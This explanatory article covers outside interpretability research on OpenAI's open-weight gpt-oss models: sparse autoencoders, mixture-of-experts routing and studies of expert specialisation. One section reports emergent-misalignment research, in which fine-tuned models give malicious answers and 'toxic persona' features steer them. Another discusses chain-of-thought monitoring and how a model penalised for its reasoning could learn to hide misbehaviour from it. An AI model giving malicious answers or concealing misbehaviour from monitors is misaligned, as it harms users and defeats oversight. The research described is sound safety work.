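# OpenAI's gpt-oss models as a subject for outside interpretability research

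## What could outside researchers examine inside OpenAI's models before gpt-oss?

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are two reasoning language models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in August 2025. They are open-weight models: anyone can download the trained parameters and run the models on their own machines. OpenAI had last allowed this for a language model with GPT-2, in 2019. It offered GPT-4 and its successors only through its own products and its API, an interface that takes in a prompt and sends back a reply. The difference matters most to interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computation inside it.

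Before August 2025, outside researchers could examine all of GPT-2's weights and activations. They could use a website to view features that OpenAI had found in GPT-4, and for GPT-4o they had only the figures in OpenAI's papers.

### What a researcher can do with the weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The model's weights are the parameters set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the numbers it computes with those weights when it processes a particular text. All the models discussed here are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads that vector and adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a prediction of the next token. In GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model,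 the vector holds 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers.

A single number in the vector rarely has a meaning of its own, so researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that ideally correspond to one concept each, such as sarcasm or French text. A feature is usually a direction in the space of possible vectors.

With the weights, a researcher can record a model's activations for any text and train a probe, which is a simple classifier, on them. For example, a probe can be trained on the activations from a thousand favourable and a thousand hostile reviews to predict which kind a new review is. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about sentiment, but the model may not use that information. To find out, the researcher can steer the model by adding a multiple of the "sentiment" direction to the residual stream while it runs, then check whether the output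 changes.

None of this works through an API, which returns text and at most some token probabilities. OpenAI did let customers fine-tune certain models by training them further on their own examples. Outsiders could therefore change how GPT-4o behaved, but they could not see what had changed inside it.

### How a TopK autoencoder finds features

Probes find only what someone thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units, called latents, chosen from a very large set. The reasoning is that any passage involves only a handful of the concepts a model represents, so a good short description of an activation should pick out those concepts.

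Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, described the version that OpenAI used on GPT-4. Write x for an activation vector. The encoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

Here b_pre is a learned offset, and each row of the matrix W_enc scores the shifted activation for one latent. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

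x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² over billions of activations.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take a four-number activation x = (7, 5, 3, 1), an offset b_pre = (1, 1, 1, 1), six latents and k = 2. Subtracting the offset leaves (6, 4, 2, 0). Suppose that each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding:

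| Latent | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, −1, 0) | −2 | 0 |

The decoder multiplies the first direction by 6 to get (3, 3, 3, 3) and the second by 4 to get (2, 2, −2, −2). It adds these together and puts the offset back, which gives (6, 6, 2, 2). Each entry differs from the original by 1, so the squared error is 4. With k = 3, the third latent would also be kept and the reconstruction would be exact, but the description would be longer.

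Suppose latent 2 stands for sarcasm. Steering towards sarcasm means adding more of its direction to the activation, for example turning (7, 5, 3, 1) into (9, 7, 1, −1). Removing the feature means subtracting its contribution from the original activation, which gives (5, 3, 5, 3). Both experiments require putting the altered vector back into the running model.

Earlier autoencoders kept the number of active latents low by penalising their total activity, which also shrank useful values towards zero and took a good deal of tuning. TopK sets the number directly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is also crude, because every token gets exactly k latents regardless of how much information there is to represent.

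### What OpenAI published about GPT-4 in June 2024

Gao and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, taken from the residual stream five sixths of the way through the network. Scaling up had been a problem because many latents in large autoencoders go "dead" and never activate again. Up to 90% did in the team's tests without countermeasures, but two changes to the training cut that to 7% in the 16-million-latent model.

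The team also devised several measures of whether the latents were meaningful. To check whether the autoencoder had recovered features that one would expect to exist, they took 61 yes-or-no classification tasks and looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. This takes little compute, but it relies on the researchers' own idea of what a natural feature is. For another measure, they tried to explain each latent by a short token pattern and counted both misses and false alarms, since loose explanations can look better than they are if false alarms are ignored. For example, the word "stop" will seem to explain a latent that responds only to the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop" if nobody checks the other places where "stop" occurs. The team also deleted latents one at a time to see how widely the effects spread over the model's predictions. Larger autoencoders generally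 did better on all of these measures, although the explanation and deletion results come from GPT-2 small.

The most telling test for GPT-4 was to replace its real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions as it predicted text. Its predictions fell to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which means that the autoencoder's 16 million latents missed much of what GPT-4 was doing at that layer. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a measure common in earlier work, which compares the damage with that from wiping the residual stream. Gao and colleagues rightly distrust that figure, since wiping the stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. OpenAI's announcement of June 6, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledged that the autoencoder was incomplete, estimated that a full map of a frontier model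 might need billions or trillions of features, and added that many of the features already found activated with no clear pattern.

OpenAI published the paper, its training code, a full suite of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and a web viewer for features of both GPT-2 small and GPT-4. The code is in a public repository, *Sparse autoencoders*, under the permissive MIT licence. OpenAI did not release GPT-4's weights or the autoencoders trained on it.

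The viewer shows documents in which a feature is active. One of the GPT-4 features that OpenAI picked out as examples responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Visitors can read the passages and judge whether that label fits, but they cannot test it by entering their own sentences, such as one about a flawed proof or a flawless person, to see where the feature stops responding. Nor can anyone outside OpenAI remove or strengthen the feature inside GPT-4 and see how the model's output changes.

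By contrast, outside researchers could run GPT-2 small themselves because its weights were public. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, added the autoencoders OpenAI had released for the model. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2024) lets users run new text through the model and look up the features it activates. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, had trained and shared an independent set of autoencoders using nothing from OpenAI except the public weights.

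Releasing the GPT-4 autoencoders as well would probably not have helped outside researchers much. An autoencoder takes an activation vector as input, and only GPT-4 produces GPT-4's activations. In the usage example in OpenAI's own repository, the script loads GPT-2, runs a prompt through it and stores the activations before opening the autoencoder. Another model's activations would not work, because each model arranges its internal space differently, often with a different number of dimensions. With a GPT-4 autoencoder but not GPT-4, researchers could have measured how close the autoencoder's directions lie to one another, but not which latents a new sentence activates. They needed GPT-4's weights more, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power could train the autoencoder themselves.

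### Persona features in GPT-4o, and the outside reproduction

A year later the same arrangement produced a more consequential result. Jan Betley and colleagues, working outside OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. They could establish the behaviour because OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service, but explaining it required examining the model's activations.

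Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had access to GPT-4o's internals as OpenAI employees. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents (k = 64) on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before chat training. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in fields such as health and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one of the resulting models listed robbing a bank first. The team ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, keeping the strength low enough that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. From these they identified the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment.

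They named the most powerful latent "toxic persona." In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and in chat data, on prompts that ask the model to play someone without scruples. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. According to OpenAI's summary of June 18, 2025, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, subtracting it suppressed the misalignment almost completely in the model trained on insecure code but less well in the one trained on bad legal information.

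The latent may also give early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good training data, the latent became more active with only 5% bad data, while the ordinary test of the model's answers detected no misalignment. That test first detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

This is stronger evidence than the 2024 viewer could offer, because the team intervened on the model and saw its behaviour change in both directions. Only OpenAI could gather it. The company released the test prompts, the grading instructions and the code for generating the datasets, but not GPT-4o or its autoencoder. It suggested that researchers continue the work on open-weight models that Edward Turner and colleagues had prepared. In December 2025, months after the gpt-oss release, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions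 with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, again used an in-house autoencoder, with about two million latents. They traced two faults, broad misalignment and undue agreement with a user's beliefs, to a single "provocative" feature.

Outside researchers were able to check the general idea on other companies' models. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) studied Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents, fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice, and searched for the features that had shifted most. These included an "evil persona" feature in Llama that responds to jailbreak prompts, and features in Qwen for sarcasm and fictional villains. Switching off ten such features at one layer significantly reduced the rate of misaligned answers in each model, though not to zero.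 Arditi and Chen did the work in May 2025 and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's project. They describe it in their post as a partial replication, but the timing makes it closer to a parallel discovery, which is stronger evidence. They released the code and the autoencoders, and Neuronpedia added a page where visitors can steer the models with these features.

The same features also grew stronger, though less so, in a control where models were fine-tuned on *good* medical advice, and Arditi and Chen had only a tentative explanation for this. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026) later supported the broad pattern. In every model it covered, misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, and weakened those for refusal and the assistant's identity. Most of the features that changed had no evident connection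 with alignment.

None of this tests the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o itself, and the two teams got different results from autoencoders trained only on pretraining text. OpenAI's found the persona features clearly. Arditi and Chen's, trained for Llama, found noticeably fewer features related to misalignment than autoencoders trained on chat data did, a result they call preliminary. The cause could be scale, since OpenAI's autoencoder had sixteen times as many latents and over 200 times as much training data. It could equally be some difference between Llama and GPT-4o. Only OpenAI can run the obvious experiment, which is to train a second autoencoder on GPT-4o with chat data and compare the two.

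## What did the gpt-oss release make available, and what was missing?

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI put the weights of both gpt-oss models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the models, even commercially, so a researcher who fine-tunes gpt-oss can publish the altered weights. OpenAI also released the tokenizer and code for running the models and formatting prompts. It did not release the training data, the training code or any earlier version of either model.

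### How the models route each token

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the main dimensions:

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 24 | 36 |
| Total parameters | 20.9 billion | 116.8 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 3.6 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Experts per layer | 32 | 128 |
| Experts used per token | 4 | 4 |
| Numbers in the residual stream | 2,880 | 2,880 |

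Both gpt-oss models are mixture-of-experts models. In each layer of an ordinary transformer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a single feed-forward network processes each token's vector. The gpt-oss models replace that network with 32 or 128 smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks four of them for each token.

Write x for the token's residual-stream vector, after a rescaling step. The router multiplies it by a learned matrix W_r to get a score for every expert:

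s = W_r x

Let T be the set of four experts with the highest scores. The router turns those four scores into weights, and the layer adds the weighted sum of the experts' outputs, y, to the residual stream:

g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_{j∈T} exp(s_j), for each expert i in T

y = Σ_{i∈T} g_i E_i(x)

Suppose the four highest scores are 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the other 28 experts in the smaller model all score 0. The four weights are about 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07, which add up to 1. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives a more general formula for mixture-of-experts models, in which the denominator sums over all the experts. The same four experts would then get only 57% of the total weight, and the layer would add a smaller vector to the stream.

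For each token, the router chooses 4 experts separately at every layer. There are 35,960 possible combinations with 32 experts and 10,668,000 with 128. The choices are easy to record, but knowing which experts were chosen does not explain what they do.

The design also explains why the larger model uses so little extra computation. Dividing the parameter counts by the number of experts gives about 25 million parameters per expert in both models. The larger model has six times as many experts, 4,608 against 768, but each token passes through only 144 of them, compared with 96 in the smaller model.

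### Why OpenAI released them

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) presents the models mainly as a complement to the company's hosted ones, for developers who want to run a model on their own hardware and for organisations that cannot afford proprietary systems. It also argues that capable open models made in the United States would help spread "democratic AI rails." OpenAI hoped the release would speed up research on safety training and alignment, but the announcement does not mention interpretability.

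OpenAI's most specific hope for researchers was that they would use the models' chain of thought, the reasoning the models write before they answer, to build and study their own monitoring systems. OpenAI said it had put no direct supervision on this text in either model. In its view, reading a model's reasoning can help detect misbehaviour as long as training has not pushed the reasoning to look good. A model penalised for what it writes there might learn to write harmless reasoning and misbehave anyway.

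One of OpenAI's examples shows the effect of not directly supervising the chain of thought during training. A developer's instruction forbade gpt-oss-120b to use the word "5" in any form, and a user asked it to count to five. The model's answer ended at "about 4.9," but it used the word freely in its chain of thought while working out how to comply. OpenAI warned developers not to show the chain of thought directly to users, since it may contain false or harmful content.

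Before the release, OpenAI tested the worst case by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b on specialised biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might. It concluded that even these versions fell short of the "High" capability level in its risk framework, and that on most of the biology tests at least one existing open model scored nearly as well. The results informed OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, which it could not take back.

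### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI describes the training data only in outline. It says the models were trained on trillions of tokens of mostly English text, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge, a cutoff of June 2024, and a filter for hazardous biological material. A researcher who finds a strange feature in gpt-oss therefore cannot search for the documents that produced it. Lasy and colleagues studied both gpt-oss and OLMoE, a smaller mixture-of-experts model with public training data, and could train their OLMoE autoencoders on the same mix of text as the model itself. They also knew how many tokens OLMoE processed in each training step, which is relevant to one of their explanations for why experts specialise as they do. OpenAI has not reported that number for gpt-oss.

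OpenAI released only the finished gpt-oss models, without a base model or intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The missing base model is probably the bigger loss for interpretability. Researchers could have compared it with the finished model to check, for example, whether a feature for refusing requests was already present after pretraining or appeared later. Wang and colleagues had that option because they could work with GPT-4o's base model. Intermediate checkpoints would have helped show more precisely when such changes happened.

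OpenAI also does not appear to have published autoencoders for gpt-oss, though it did for GPT-2 small. In October 2026, the only OpenAI releases listed on Neuronpedia were the GPT-2 autoencoders and a project on weight-sparse transformers. The site's one gpt-oss release came from Andy Arditi, an outside researcher.

Google DeepMind supplied much more for its own open-weight family, Gemma 3, by releasing Gemma Scope 2, a suite of sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an autoencoder but learns to predict a feed-forward network's output from its input, so it describes what the network does as well as what the model represents. Neuronpedia lists base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 at all five sizes (270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters). Researchers can therefore compare the model before and after instruction tuning without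 first training their own tools, a comparison that isn't possible with gpt-oss.

In November 2025, OpenAI released weight-sparse transformers, which are small models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. Each unit connects to few others, so researchers can trace a complete circuit by hand. The one on Neuronpedia, CircuitGPT-Python, handles Python code. These models may show what a readable circuit looks like, but they don't replace tools that work on gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained for performance rather than legibility.

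### Why existing tools did not fit

Researchers who downloaded gpt-oss also had to adapt their software, because OpenAI stored the expert weights, which make up over 90% of each model, in a compressed format called MXFP4. The format stores each weight as a 4-bit value (0, ½, 1, 1½, 2, 3, 4, 6 or one of their negatives), which is multiplied by an 8-bit scale shared by a block of 32 weights. With a scale of ¼, for example, a weight of 0.8 becomes 3 × ¼ = 0.75. Including the scale, each weight takes an average of 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits.

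The compression lets the smaller model run in 16 GB of memory and the larger one on a single 80 GB graphics processor. It doesn't make the residual stream harder to record, because OpenAI compressed only the expert weights. But fine-tuning the experts, or tracing how a small change passes through them, usually means unpacking the weights to 16 bits each, which increases the smaller model to about 42 GB and the larger to about 234 GB. Unpacking does not recover any detail lost in compression, but little is missing in practice because OpenAI post-trained the models with the weights already in MXFP4, so the compressed version is the one it meant people to use.

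The prompt format is a less obvious problem. OpenAI trained the models on a format called harmony, in which special tokens mark where each message starts and ends, who wrote it, and which of three channels it belongs to. The "analysis" channel holds the chain of thought, "commentary" holds calls to outside tools, and "final" holds the answer for the user. OpenAI warns that the models need this format to perform at their best, so activations recorded on plain text may differ from those in normal use. Averaging activations over a whole reply also mixes the reasoning with the answer. Developers are supposed to delete the reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so a researcher who leaves it in is studying the model under unusual conditions.

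The experts differ most from what older tools assume. Software for ordinary transformers is built for one feed-forward network per layer, with the same neurons to read at every token. In gpt-oss-20b, 28 of the 32 experts in a layer compute nothing for a given token, so they have no activations to record. A transcoder would have to reproduce the router's choice of experts as well as their computations. Steering is also less predictable, because if the added vector raises an unused expert's score above the fourth-highest, that expert replaces one of the four in use. Attention differs from GPT-2's too, because a learned term lets each head attend to nothing, so its attention weights can add up to less than 1.

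### Arditi's autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b

An autoencoder trained on the residual stream avoids most of these problems because its input is the vector passed between layers, regardless of which experts contributed to it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had one for layer 15 of gpt-oss-20b on Hugging Face by August 8, three days after the release. Its name indicates that it was made for a hackathon. In September 2025, Arditi, who co-wrote the persona study on Llama and Qwen, released a set of autoencoders for several layers of the model.

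His autoencoders use BatchTopK, which relaxes TopK's rule of exactly k latents per token. Bussmann and colleagues (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead applied the limit to a whole batch of tokens at once. For a batch of n tokens, training keeps the k × n largest scores wherever they fall. Take two tokens, four latents and k = 2:

| | Scores | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
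| Token A | 9, 7, 6, 1 | 9, 7 | 9, 7, 6 |
| Token B | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 5, 1 | 5 |

Both methods keep four scores, but TopK drops a 6 to keep a 1. If the latents' directions are at right angles and have length 1, as in the earlier toy case, the total squared error is 37 with TopK and 2 with BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK also gave better reconstructions of real activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

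Ranking across a batch would be awkward after training, because the latents active for one sentence would depend on the other sentences in the batch. *BatchTopK*, the method's first write-up, therefore proposed using one fixed threshold for all latents at that stage. In the example, a threshold of 3 keeps the same four scores.

Each of Arditi's gpt-oss autoencoders has 131,072 latents, about 45 for every number in the residual stream. They come in two versions, which average 64 and 128 active latents per token. Lasy and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the activations each one failed to reconstruct, at five depths:

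| Before layer | 64 active latents | 128 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| 8 | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| 12 | 17.2% | 13.7% |
| 16 | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| 20 | 14.6% | 11.7% |

Fewer than 1% of the latents were dead in any autoencoder. Results from around layer 16 deserve the most caution, since the autoencoders there miss about a fifth of the variation, and doubling the number of active latents does not help much. The percentages do not measure how much the missing variation affects the model's predictions. Measuring that would require repeating on gpt-oss the substitution test that OpenAI ran on GPT-4.

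The training text was probably a mix of web-style documents and chat. For the related autoencoders on Llama and Qwen, Arditi and Chen used 500 million activations, about 70% from pretraining text and 30% from chat. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study that reused their released settings, names the main sources as the Pile, a large public text collection, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million chatbot conversations. Neither contains gpt-oss's own long chains of thought, so if Arditi used the same mix for gpt-oss, the autoencoders may describe the model's reasoning less well than how it handles ordinary text.

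Neuronpedia made the autoencoders usable without programming. Its newsletter *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, from November 2025, announced a page for every latent, with the chat and non-chat passages that activate it most strongly and a label written by another language model. Visitors can enter their own text to see which latents respond, and can switch between the raw harmony tokens and a more readable display. Neuronpedia added steering slightly later. The page for latent 58915 at layer 11, for example, has a steering panel and the label "car models," which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote. (Neuronpedia numbers each position by the layer just completed, so its layer 11 seems to be the position before layer 12 in the table above.) The page gives no score for the label, which is a guess from the strongest examples, and a user should test it on new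 sentences before relying on it.

This is much more than OpenAI's GPT-4 viewer allowed, but the coverage has hardly grown since. Neuronpedia's October 2026 list included autoencoders for newer models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, but Arditi's set was its only one for gpt-oss. It had no gpt-oss transcoders and nothing for gpt-oss-120b. Compute requirements alone may not explain the gap, at least for small autoencoders. Lasy and colleagues trained four for OLMoE, with 32,768 latents each, in about two hours on one GPU. Running a model the size of gpt-oss-120b to collect the activations would take more compute.

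Between September 22 and November 4, 2026, OpenAI announced several closed GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models but no open-weight language model.

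## What have researchers found inside gpt-oss?

The clearest findings are about the experts. In gpt-oss-20b, a single expert usually handles many unrelated kinds of text, but the sequence of experts a token passes through over several layers is more closely related to the token's meaning. In gpt-oss-120b, suppressing experts associated with planning shortened the model's output by 31% to 56% with no loss of accuracy on four benchmarks.

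### What an expert might specialise in

The usual explanation for the success of mixture-of-experts models is that each expert specialises in part of the data, so the model can leave most of them idle for any given token. Researchers who looked in earlier models for experts in subjects such as medicine or mathematics mostly found no clear pattern. Lasy and colleagues argue that those researchers were looking for the wrong kind of specialisation.

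Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts, far fewer than the number of distinct topics, grammatical constructions and formats in text. Lasy and colleagues call these small categories micro-domains. Each expert has to cover many of them, and the two hypotheses differ on whether these are related. Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, an expert covers parts of one broader domain, so an expert in medicine might cover anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, an expert covers unrelated micro-domains, which might include injuries, circuit components and the ends of brand names.

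There are two reasons to expect the second. One is that topics sharing the same weights can interfere with each other when they appear together. A passage about bruises seldom mentions diodes, so an expert can use the same weights for both with little risk of confusing them. Sharing is harder for anatomy and diseases, which often appear together. The other reason is that developers usually train these models with a penalty for sending too many tokens to a few experts. If a training batch contains only a few topics, the penalty pushes tokens about the same topic towards different experts.

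Interference looks like the better explanation. OLMoE was trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which would normally contain many topics, yet Lasy and colleagues found OLMoE's experts about as mixed as those of gpt-oss-20b. The second explanation could still be right if the penalty applied to much smaller groups of text.

### How RouterInterp describes an expert

RouterInterp, the team's method, uses autoencoder latents to stand for micro-domains. For gpt-oss-20b, these came from both versions of Arditi's autoencoders. (The paper cites the Neuronpedia newsletter that announced them, but its download link leads to Arditi's files.)

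The first stage finds the latents that help to get each expert selected. In gpt-oss-20b, the router picks an expert if its score beats the fourth-highest score among the other 31. The difference is the expert's routing margin:

m_i = s_i − τ_i

Here s_i is expert i's score and τ_i is the fourth-highest score among the others. RouterInterp estimates how much latent f contributes to the margin as

c_if = z_f (d_f · ∇m_i)

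where z_f is the latent's activation, d_f is its direction, and the gradient ∇m_i describes how the margin changes as the activation vector changes.

Suppose an expert scores 2.4 and the fourth-highest of the others scores 2.0. The margin is 0.4, so the router picks the expert. If a latent has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the margin, the latent contributes 0.6. Removing it would lower the margin to about −0.2, and the router would no longer pick the expert.

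For each expert, RouterInterp averages a latent's positive contributions to the expert's margin over the tokens the expert receives, then subtracts the average over the tokens it doesn't. It subtracts because a latent that raises the margin everywhere does little to explain when the router picks that expert. RouterInterp assigns each latent to at most one expert and keeps the top 45 latents for each one.

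In the second stage, RouterInterp collects passages where each of those latents is active and sorts them by whether the router picked the expert. In the third, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5 reads both groups and writes a single description of when the router picks the expert. For one randomly chosen expert at layer 12, the description covers words for injuries such as "bruised" and "blister", code and other technical writing, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors.

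### One domain or many?

To compare the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues took each expert's 20 most predictive latents, had a language model label them, and sorted the labels into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert handled one coherent domain, its 20 latents should all fall into one cluster. At layer 20, the deepest layer tested, an expert's latents fell into 11.3 clusters on average. Twenty latents placed at random among 50 clusters of equal size would occupy about 16.6 on average (50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰)). The experts are therefore closer to a random mixture than to a single domain, though they keep some coherence.

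A prediction of exactly 1 is too strict, because dividing 50 clusters as evenly as possible among 32 experts would still give some experts two. The real clusters probably differ in size, which would lower the number expected by chance below 16.6. But 11.3 is still much too high for the domain hypothesis.

The team also ran about 10 million tokens through the model from 16 parts of the Pile, including code, legal documents and scientific papers. Most experts received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the total, though some were strongly skewed towards one source. This result counts against specialisation by broad subject, but the test would not detect experts that specialise by grammar, since every source contains verbs and commas.

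### How well the latents predict routing

For each expert, Lasy and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the active latents whether the router would pick that expert. They compared this with a probe that used the 128 largest numbers in the residual stream, and with a simple count of which experts usually go with each pair of consecutive tokens. They measured success by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted selections that were right) and recall (the share of real selections that the probe found). A perfect F1 is 1, and macro-F1 is the average F1 across experts.

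The last column of the table gives a separate score for the written descriptions. All the autoencoder results are for the version with 128 active latents:

| Layer | Token pairs | Largest numbers | Latents | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

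The latents predict routing best at four of the five layers. No probe of this kind could predict routing perfectly, because the autoencoders read the residual stream before the layer's attention step and the router acts after it.

The latents are weakest at layer 16, where they do worse than the raw numbers and barely better than token pairs. Lasy and colleagues suggest that poor reconstruction is the cause, since the autoencoders miss the most at this layer. That is probably only part of the explanation. The 64-latent autoencoder at layer 12 misses 17% of the variation and still reaches 0.69, while the 128-latent one at layer 16 misses 19% and reaches only 0.44. Such a small difference in reconstruction is unlikely to explain such a large drop, unless the router uses the part missing at layer 16.

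The probes depend on many latents. At layer 20, keeping only the strongest latent for each token cuts the score from 0.79 to 0.28. Lasy and colleagues take this as support for superposed specialisation, but it is weaker evidence than the clusters, because a single broad domain such as medicine would also span many latents.

In a harder test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna read each written description and judged whether it matched the highlighted tokens in new passages. The router had picked the expert in 15% of these cases. The descriptions had a mean F1 of 0.49, compared with 0.42 for descriptions that Claude wrote from the expert's passages without using latents, 0.30 for a list of the 100 tokens most often sent to the expert, and 0.26 for answering "yes" every time.

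The latents clearly help, but the descriptions are far from a full account of routing. More than half of the passages that Luna accepted were wrong. Errors in Luna's judgment probably don't explain this, since its judgments matched those of human judges on 86% of a sample of 150 passages, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%.

The descriptions also do best at layer 4 and worst at layer 20, where the latents are most predictive. A language model seems to lose much of the information in the later layers' latents when it turns 45 of them into a paragraph.

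### Why other studies describe experts as specialists

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They describe experts as fine-grained task specialists, each with a job such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. But their expert labels come from OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3, not from gpt-oss.

The researchers included gpt-oss-20b only in an earlier part of the study, where they tested how well single neurons could identify concepts such as verbs or code comments in 12 models. Neurons inside experts identified concepts better than neurons in ordinary feed-forward networks, especially in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts for each token. This result describes the models as a group, and it applies to individual neurons rather than whole experts. An expert could contain one neuron that responds only to injuries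 and another that responds only to diodes, and the expert as a whole would still respond to a mix of unrelated concepts.

Herbst and colleagues labeled whole experts by finding the passages where each one adds the largest vector to the residual stream. For each expert, they gave a language model 20 of these passages, asked for a one-sentence description, and tested the description on 10 more of them and 10 from other experts. Most experts scored above 0.8. But the test covers only the passages where an expert contributes most, so a description can fit those well and miss most of what the expert does. Also, half the test passages were positive examples, so answering "yes" every time would score 0.67.

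Lasy and colleagues tried this labelling method on gpt-oss-20b, where it scored 0.38 on their own, stricter test. An expert's largest contributions are evidently a poor predictor of when the model uses that expert. The two teams disagree about OLMoE, which both studied. Herbst and colleagues hold that most of its experts can each be described by one short label, while Lasy and colleagues found that an expert's 20 most predictive latents spread over 10.8 clusters on average.

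The conflict is less direct with *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers only Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers trained autoencoders on the output of the model's mixture-of-experts layers. Because that output is a weighted sum, they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each latent. At layer 30, 62% of the latents had a single main contributor. Latents driven by the same expert also tended to share a theme. For one expert, 87% of the sampled latents concerned Java, compared with 2% of those sampled from the other experts. However, another expert's latents combined algorithms with exercise and health.

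RouterInterp measures what leads the router to pick an expert, whereas Zhuo and colleagues measured what the expert adds once picked. Both results could hold in the same model. The router might send an expert tokens about bruises, diodes and brand names, while the expert makes a large difference only to the tokens about diodes. In addition, Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, four times as many as gpt-oss-20b, so each has fewer micro-domains to cover.

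Researchers could separate these explanations by training an autoencoder on the expert output of gpt-oss-20b, which Arditi's autoencoders do not cover. Also running RouterInterp on gpt-oss-120b would help show how much the number of experts matters.

### The path through several layers

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, agree that a single expert handles a mix of things. They propose following a token through several layers instead of studying experts one at a time, and tested the idea on six models, including gpt-oss-20b.

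The router can use only part of the residual stream to score experts. Any component at right angles to every row of the router's matrix has no effect on the scores. Suppose the residual stream vector is (3, 4, 5) and every expert's row has a zero in the third position. The scores then depend only on (3, 4, 0), the visible part, and changing the 5 cannot change which experts the router picks. In gpt-oss-20b, the visible part has at most 32 dimensions out of 2,880, one for each expert. The selected experts still process the whole vector.

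In the middle layers of all six models, the visible part carried little information about a token's identity, language or position. RouterInterp's results fit this, since token pairs predict routing much worse at layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b than at layer 4.

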